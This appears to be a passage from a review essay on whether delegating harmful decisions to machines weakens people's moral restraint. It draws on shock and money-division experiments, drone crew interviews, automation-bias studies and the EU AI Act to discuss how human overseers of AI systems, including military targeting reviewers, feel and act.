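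An experiment in Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* comes closer to harming an individual. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT in the transfer, although this made the experiment much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less. ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. Its role was therefore much like that of Caspar's machine, except that it could hold a conversation.

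These participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so those who already planned to give little may have been more likely to use it. But people with generous dispositions were more likely to use it than selfish people. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that this is because generous people feel worse about keeping the money, and so gain more from having something else to blame.

Participants who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it, as expected if they were shifting blame. But someone who has just used ChatGPT to send a stranger a small sum also has a motive to say it was responsible. To isolate the effect of blame, the researchers gave a control group an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps. Caspar's button-pressing device is more like that program than like ChatGPT. If the responsibility view is right, a conversational machine might therefore have changed how many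 shocks commanders ordered, even though the plain device did not.

Acting through a machine can also make people more generous. Köbis and colleagues cite work by Elias Fernández Domingos and others, who found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where a group must contribute money to avoid a shared loss. A player who commits a machine to a plan in advance may avoid the temptation to hold back later. The finding makes it hard to attribute selfish behaviour to delegation in general.

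### Linking conduct to the response to pain

None of these experiments on money can show that people do more harm because they respond less to a victim's pain, since nobody was in pain. In the die-roll task, participants also gave their instructions before the machine reported anything, so they could have been influenced by how they imagined they would feel about the outcome, but not by their actual reaction to it. The results show that delegation can weaken restraint in another way, most plausibly by letting people avoid saying, or admitting to themselves, what they want.

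It is also unclear what participants felt. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions at the end of all four of their main studies and found no clear pattern. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical draft, points out that experiments on delegated wrongdoing have not measured the sense of agency either. It proposes, without experimental evidence, that people may experience a highly personalised AI system's actions as their own, and fail to notice harm because everything the system does seems like their own good judgement. If so, people could do more harm through a machine without any loss in their sense of agency.

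To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would have to measure the vicarious pain response and the amount of harm in the same people when they act directly and when they delegate. For example, a participant could choose each shock herself in one block of trials. In another, she could set a dial between avoiding shocks and maximizing earnings, then watch the victim's hand while a machine decided when to give shocks. The main question would be whether the people whose response to the shocks fell most when they delegated also allowed the most additional shocks. The analysis would need to adjust for how often shocks occurred, because a participant who set the dial closer to maximizing earnings would see more of them.

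A simpler version would need no brain recordings. Half the participants would see the victim's hand, and the other half would know about the shocks but see nothing. If delegation increases harm by weakening the response to visible pain, it should make little difference to the participants who can't see the hand. If delegation increases the number of shocks equally in both groups, the increase must have another cause, such as not having to choose each shock.

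## What the findings imply for people who oversee AI systems

People who oversee AI systems do several jobs, and only some of them resemble a role in Caspar's experiments. An overseer may give a system a task, approve or reject what it proposes, watch it work with the power to stop it, or have to answer for something it did on its own. One can match these jobs to the laboratory roles by asking who decides on the harm and whose action triggers it. No experiment has tested these matches, so any conclusions drawn from them are inferences.

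| Overseer's job | Closest laboratory role | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing a system | Commander of a machine | The system may choose its own means |
| Approving its proposals | Intermediary | She is free to refuse |
| Monitoring with a veto | None | Harm follows if she does nothing |
| Answering for a system that acts uninstructed | None | She neither decides nor presses anything |

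Someone who instructs an AI system makes a decision that the machine carries out, as in Caspar's experiments. But Caspar's device could only press the button that lit up, whereas an AI system may work out how to reach a goal. Instructing such a system can be more like setting the profit dial in the die-roll experiments than ordering a single shock.

Approving proposals is more like passing on an order, because the idea of doing harm comes from elsewhere. In Caspar's Study 3, participants who relayed the experimenter's choice to a machine had a P3 about half as large as when they chose for themselves. The comparison is loose, though, because the experimenter gave orders, while an overseer's job is to reject bad proposals. She may respond more like a commander if she weighs each proposal, and more like an intermediary if she approves nearly everything.

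In every laboratory role, a shock came only if the participant pressed a button, whereas a person with a veto must act to prevent harm. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, sets out the usual military terms in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). A person "in the loop" must authorise each use of force, and a person "on the loop" supervises a system that fires unless she stops it. "Off the loop" means that nobody takes part. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to overrule the computer during the Iraq war. Patriot shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

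### Keeping the victim in view

If the distance view is right, an overseer should be able to see the people her decisions harm, and there should be as few steps as possible between the decision and the harm. Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", letting people distance themselves morally from what they do. A missile controller a thousand miles from the target sees symbols on a screen. The computer may also seem to have made the decision, so she can hold it responsible.

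Her medical example involves only the second of these effects. Hospitals used a program called APACHE to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but a busy doctor who has often found it accurate might come to feel that the computer made the decision to end life support. The patient may be in front of the doctor the whole time, so keeping the victim visible would not remove this kind of buffer.

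Cummings relies partly on Milgram's experiments for the effect of distance itself. But her figure for volunteers who could see the learner comes from the version in which they also had to hold his hand to the shock plate, so it may overstate the effect of seeing him.

She also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who reports almost no refusals to fire from long range but a significant number in hand-to-hand combat. Soldiers fighting hand to hand are in much greater danger than those who launch missiles, so some may refuse out of fear for themselves.

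### What drone crews report

Drone crews are a useful test of the claim that distance numbs people to the harm they do, because they kill from thousands of miles away but see their targets in detail. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of the Royal Air Force's Reaper crews, examines how seeing targets this closely can make them seem human again.

For *Distance in War* (2015), Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer, interviewed more than a hundred pilots and sensor operators who had killed people with Predator or Reaper drones. Nearly three-quarters reported an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third reported negative emotions. Nearly a quarter had both positive and negative emotions about the same strike, typically satisfaction at protecting troops and regret at taking a life. When Campo also counted social and cognitive reactions, 94 per cent had responded in some way. Every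 interviewee rejected the comparison of drone operations to a video game.

These interviews are evidence against the idea that distance removes feeling, but they do not show whether distance reduces it. Campo had no comparison group of infantry or bomber crews, and acknowledges that distance may weaken reactions. The crews interviewed also had a reason to stress how seriously they took their job, because they were talking to a fellow officer and outsiders had accused them of treating it as a game.

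The distance view can account for the crews' reactions if they depend on how much of the victim a person sees. A drone operator may watch a man for hours before killing him, then zoom in on the body to assess the damage. A bomber crew flying directly over a target may see much less. On this account, drone crews' reactions are a poor guide to how people will react when they oversee an AI system that shows them only a list of coordinates.

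An operator's strong feelings do not always benefit the people in the target area. In Campo's interviews, crews responded emotionally most often to the safety of friendly ground troops, even though they had never met those troops. An operator who hears soldiers under fire asking for help may want to strike sooner. Making an overseer feel more could therefore increase the harm she approves, depending on whom she sees and hears.

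Rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in drone crews offer less direct evidence. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cite a study in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months, compared with the 10 to 18 per cent typical of deployed combat troops. They also state that drone operators' rates are comparable to those of combat troops and sometimes higher. The diagnosis usually requires exposure to death or serious injury, and doctors may not count killing by remote control, so a lower rate may partly reflect the definition. Stigma may also discourage operators from reporting symptoms.

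Even an accurate rate would not measure how much crews feel for the victim. Crews lose sleep and often work twelve-hour shifts, and an earlier Air Force study that Campo cites attributed their emotional exhaustion mainly to shift work and long hours.

The difference between surveillance and strike crews is more informative. Both watch people die on similar screens, but according to Xue and colleagues, crews who carry out strikes report more guilt, shame and brooding after missions. This fits the responsibility view, because the two groups differ in their part in the deaths. However, Xue and colleagues call some of this evidence preliminary, and formal PTSD rates may not differ between the groups.

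### Naming one responsible person

On the responsibility view, an organisation should make clear that one person is responsible for each harmful decision, so that she cannot leave it to her colleagues or the machine. Cummings similarly suggests designing systems so that as few people as possible take part in a decision. She cites research showing that people put in less effort when working in groups than when working alone, and suspects that they may treat the computer as another member of the group.

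There is some evidence that accountability improves oversight. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Cummings describes, people who had to justify how they performed in a flight simulator made fewer errors from relying on automation and performed better overall. This may be because they checked their instruments more carefully, whether or not they felt more for anyone who might be hurt. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about dishonest delegation to AI, Nils Köbis also wants interfaces that make it harder for people to use the machine to avoid responsibility.

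In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, identifies a danger in this approach. When a complex system fails, a person who had little control over it can take the blame. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

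Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and coolant drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the substitute reading suggested that there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps.

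Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make the accident worse. But managers had known about problems with the pipe for weeks and had chosen to keep the reactor running, and the designers had left the operators to infer the water level from a misleading gauge. Elish objects to blaming only the operators because doing so excuses the managers, designers and regulators.

An overseer of an AI system could end up in the same position. If she has a few seconds to judge a recommendation she cannot check, naming her as the responsible person lets the public know whom to blame but gives her no more control. *Who is controlling whom?*, a paper on AI in security, uses the term "moral scapegoats" for people who keep the final decision and so take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

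That paper considers reversing the roles, so that an AI system directs and a human carries out the act. The person who kills would then be someone who can bear moral responsibility. But she would be in much the same position as Caspar's participants when they acted directly under orders, and their vicarious pain response was weaker then than when they chose freely. Reversing the roles removes a step between her and the victim, which should help if the distance view is right, but it also takes away her decision, which should make things worse if the responsibility view is right.

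Some philosophers think that nobody can properly be held responsible for certain harms. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, explain the argument, which Robert Sparrow applied to weapons. A machine that learns and chooses its own targets may do something that neither its programmer nor its commander could foresee or control. They argue that it would be unfair to blame either person, and pointless to blame the machine because it cannot suffer punishment. Other philosophers reply that a commander who chooses to use an unpredictable weapon is responsible for what it does.

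Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which a general sends out an aircraft and its pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The pilot was human in half the stories and an AI in the other half. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both cases, so people are unlikely to excuse a war crime because a machine committed it. They will probably look for someone to hold responsible, and the nearest overseer is an easy person to choose.

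Being formally responsible for a decision is also different from feeling responsible for it, and on this view only the feeling should affect the vicarious pain response. A person who knows she will be blamed for decisions she does not really control may feel trapped and focus on protecting herself. To make her feel responsible for the outcome, an organisation would probably have to give her the time, information and authority to change it.

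### When an AI recommends killing

Three recent experiments tested how AI advice affects decisions about killing. None measured brain responses to pain, but they show how people behave in a role close to that of an overseer who approves proposals.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators. They decided whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Each cadet completed three blocks: one without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced their decisions.

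Cadets felt less responsible when working with either the aggressive or the conservative AI, so having an adviser may be enough to lower felt responsibility. If only the aggressive AI had lowered it, the cadets might have been excusing attacks they regretted. The experiment had no human adviser, so the effect may not be specific to machines. An implicit measure of the sense of agency rose in the morally difficult trials.

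In Caspar's Study 2, by contrast, people felt more responsible and had a larger P3 when a machine carried out their orders. The machine's role may explain the difference. In Study 2 it replaced a human executor and had no part in the decision, whereas the cadets' AI contributed to the decision. People can blame a machine that advises them, but they may have nobody else to blame when it only carries out their orders.

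*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine whose advice is random. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave an answer that disagreed with theirs half the time, at random. Participants then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

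| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants were right 41.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent if they had always given way to the robot, so they kept little of what they had known. They gave way even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. Its appearance mattered only slightly. Participants changed 65.1 per cent of the answers that a machine disagreed with when it displayed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for a talking humanoid.

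Participants seem to have deferred to the robot mainly because they thought it was better at the task. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and those who thought it more intelligent changed their answers more often. They were also less sure of the answers they abandoned than of those they kept. It is reasonable to defer to a seemingly better judge when unsure, so their deference does not show that they cared little about the victims. They were in fact less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

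The task was deliberately hard, participants never learned whether they had been right, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real targeting. Trained analysts with more time might resist bad advice better. The study also had no human adviser, so participants might have followed a person's bad advice just as often.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) included both robot and human advisers. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they could sacrifice soldiers to save civilians or the reverse. Their five options ranged from the death of all the soldiers, with about 6 million dead in total, to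 the death of all the civilians, with about 4 million dead.

After each cadet made an initial choice, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their first choice. Nineteen cadets' final choices protected civilians more than their first choices did, and one cadet's protected them less.

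The robot was about as persuasive as the person, though the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and no group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they thought about the question again. The advice also pointed out a consideration that a cadet might have overlooked, so its content may have influenced cadets as well as the assistant's authority.

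In the cadets' written explanations, never more than 8 per cent of responses claimed to be simply following the assistant. Some cadets with a robot assistant said they distrusted it, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". On the responsibility view, this is mildly reassuring because the cadets treated the choice as theirs. But nearly half of them changed their choice after advice, so asking overseers whether they rely on an AI may not reveal how much it influences them.

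### Procedure instead of feeling

Sceptics about the brain measures would design oversight to catch mistakes whatever the overseer feels. Many disasters support this approach, because the people involved were misinformed and not obviously callous. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. As Cummings recounts, the controllers thought the plane was descending towards the ship when it was climbing. The display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings and work it out in their heads or on paper during a battle. Greater feeling for the passengers would not have corrected the display, and the crew did not know there were any passengers.

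The main procedural problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and ignore evidence against it. Cummings cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 people made errors by following incorrect automated instructions that they could have checked. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request, since similar measures reduced overreliance on AI in a meal-planning task. But participants in their own experiments committed to an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still deferred to it. Making a first judgement is evidently not enough when people cannot go back and check it.

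Tossell and colleagues recommend that AI advisers present competing values at the same time. A cadet who hears the case for fewer deaths and the case for protecting civilians together has less reason to switch between them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that people can control a system through the judgement they exercise when they develop, test and deploy it, without having to press a button at the last moment, provided that someone remains responsible if it goes wrong. The argument applies especially to systems that do things people cannot do themselves.

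DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against relying on procedure alone. It distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct from logs and data how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. An organisation could have a perfect record of every approval even if nobody had considered whether a strike was right.

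Campo's interviews suggest that feelings can also be useful. Twenty-two crew members described being told to strike a target when something "did not feel right". They delayed, investigated and recommended or demanded a different course, and all of them believed that they had prevented unintended casualties. Only their own accounts support this, and Campo did not count how often a similar feeling delayed a justified strike. But their unease led them to make further checks that a rigid procedure might not have required. A good procedure could let an overseer pause a decision before she can explain her doubts.

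### What the rules ask of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A second check may catch an error that one person missed, but by Cummings's argument about groups, each person may also leave the checking to the other.

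These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not require human oversight of a weapon used only by the military.

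The main international forum on autonomous weapons is a group of government experts that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that human control has been a core theme of the group's discussions. Under its 2023 mandate, the group is to work out elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. In the United States, a January 2023 Defense Department directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

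Bode criticises the common approach of requiring a human in or on the loop. These rules seldom account for overseers' skills and weaknesses or for how the machine influences their behaviour, so a person at the end of a process dominated by AI may provide only the appearance of control. Bode also argues that earlier choices, such as how to prepare the data, receive too little attention. Article 14 addresses part of this criticism by mentioning automation bias and requiring that overseers can understand the system.

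None of these rules requires the overseer to feel anything for the people affected. Article 14 concerns what she understands and can do, and the American directive concerns her judgement. This approach is closest to the sceptics' advice, though the reason may only be that regulators can inspect a stop button or a training record more easily than a person's feelings.

### A reviewer with two hundred strikes to approve

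Suppose an AI system proposes 200 strikes during an eight-hour shift, and one reviewer must approve or reject each, with an average of 144 seconds per strike. She sees a still image and the system's assessment, and never learns what happened at the target. Ten of the proposals are mistakes that would kill civilians. Working alone, she would recognise eight of them.

If the reviewer gave way to the AI as often as participants did in Holbrook's second experiment, she would drop about two-thirds of her objections. She would then approve roughly five of the eight mistakes she had recognised and the two she had missed, so about seven of the ten strikes on civilians would go ahead. The number might be lower, because Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to give way when they had initially identified the target as civilian. It might be higher if she were tired and had found the system right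 190 times out of 200.

All three views imply that the reviewer will not have a vicarious pain response, because that response requires seeing someone in pain and she sees nobody. The views differ on what would help.

| Change | Distance view | Responsibility view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show her live video of each strike | Restores much of the missing feeling and makes her more careful | Helps little if she thinks the AI chose the targets | May change her brain response without catching more mistakes |
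| Make her the named decision-maker, with time to investigate | Helps little while the victims stay out of sight | Makes her feel responsible and more willing to refuse | Helps because she can investigate, whatever she feels |
| Give her a second, independent source on each target | Little effect on feeling | Little effect, unless it makes the decision feel more like hers | Catches more mistakes |

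A reviewer sees video of a strike after she has approved it, so the video can save only people affected by later proposals. It would help most if it showed her that she had been wrong, since she could then learn to trust the system less. That benefit would come from the information, which a written report of civilian deaths might provide equally well. An organisation could test whether seeing the victims adds anything by showing some reviewers the video during training exercises and giving others the same facts in writing. It could then insert proposals that it knows to be wrong and count how many each group rejects.

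Watching the video would also be hard on the reviewer. If she approved most of the proposals, she would watch well over a hundred strikes in a shift, and some of Campo's interviewees struggled for weeks after a single strike. She might become distressed, look away or get used to it. Caspar's participants saw only a few dozen mild shocks in each role, so their reactions give little idea of how anyone would respond after seeing a thousand deaths.
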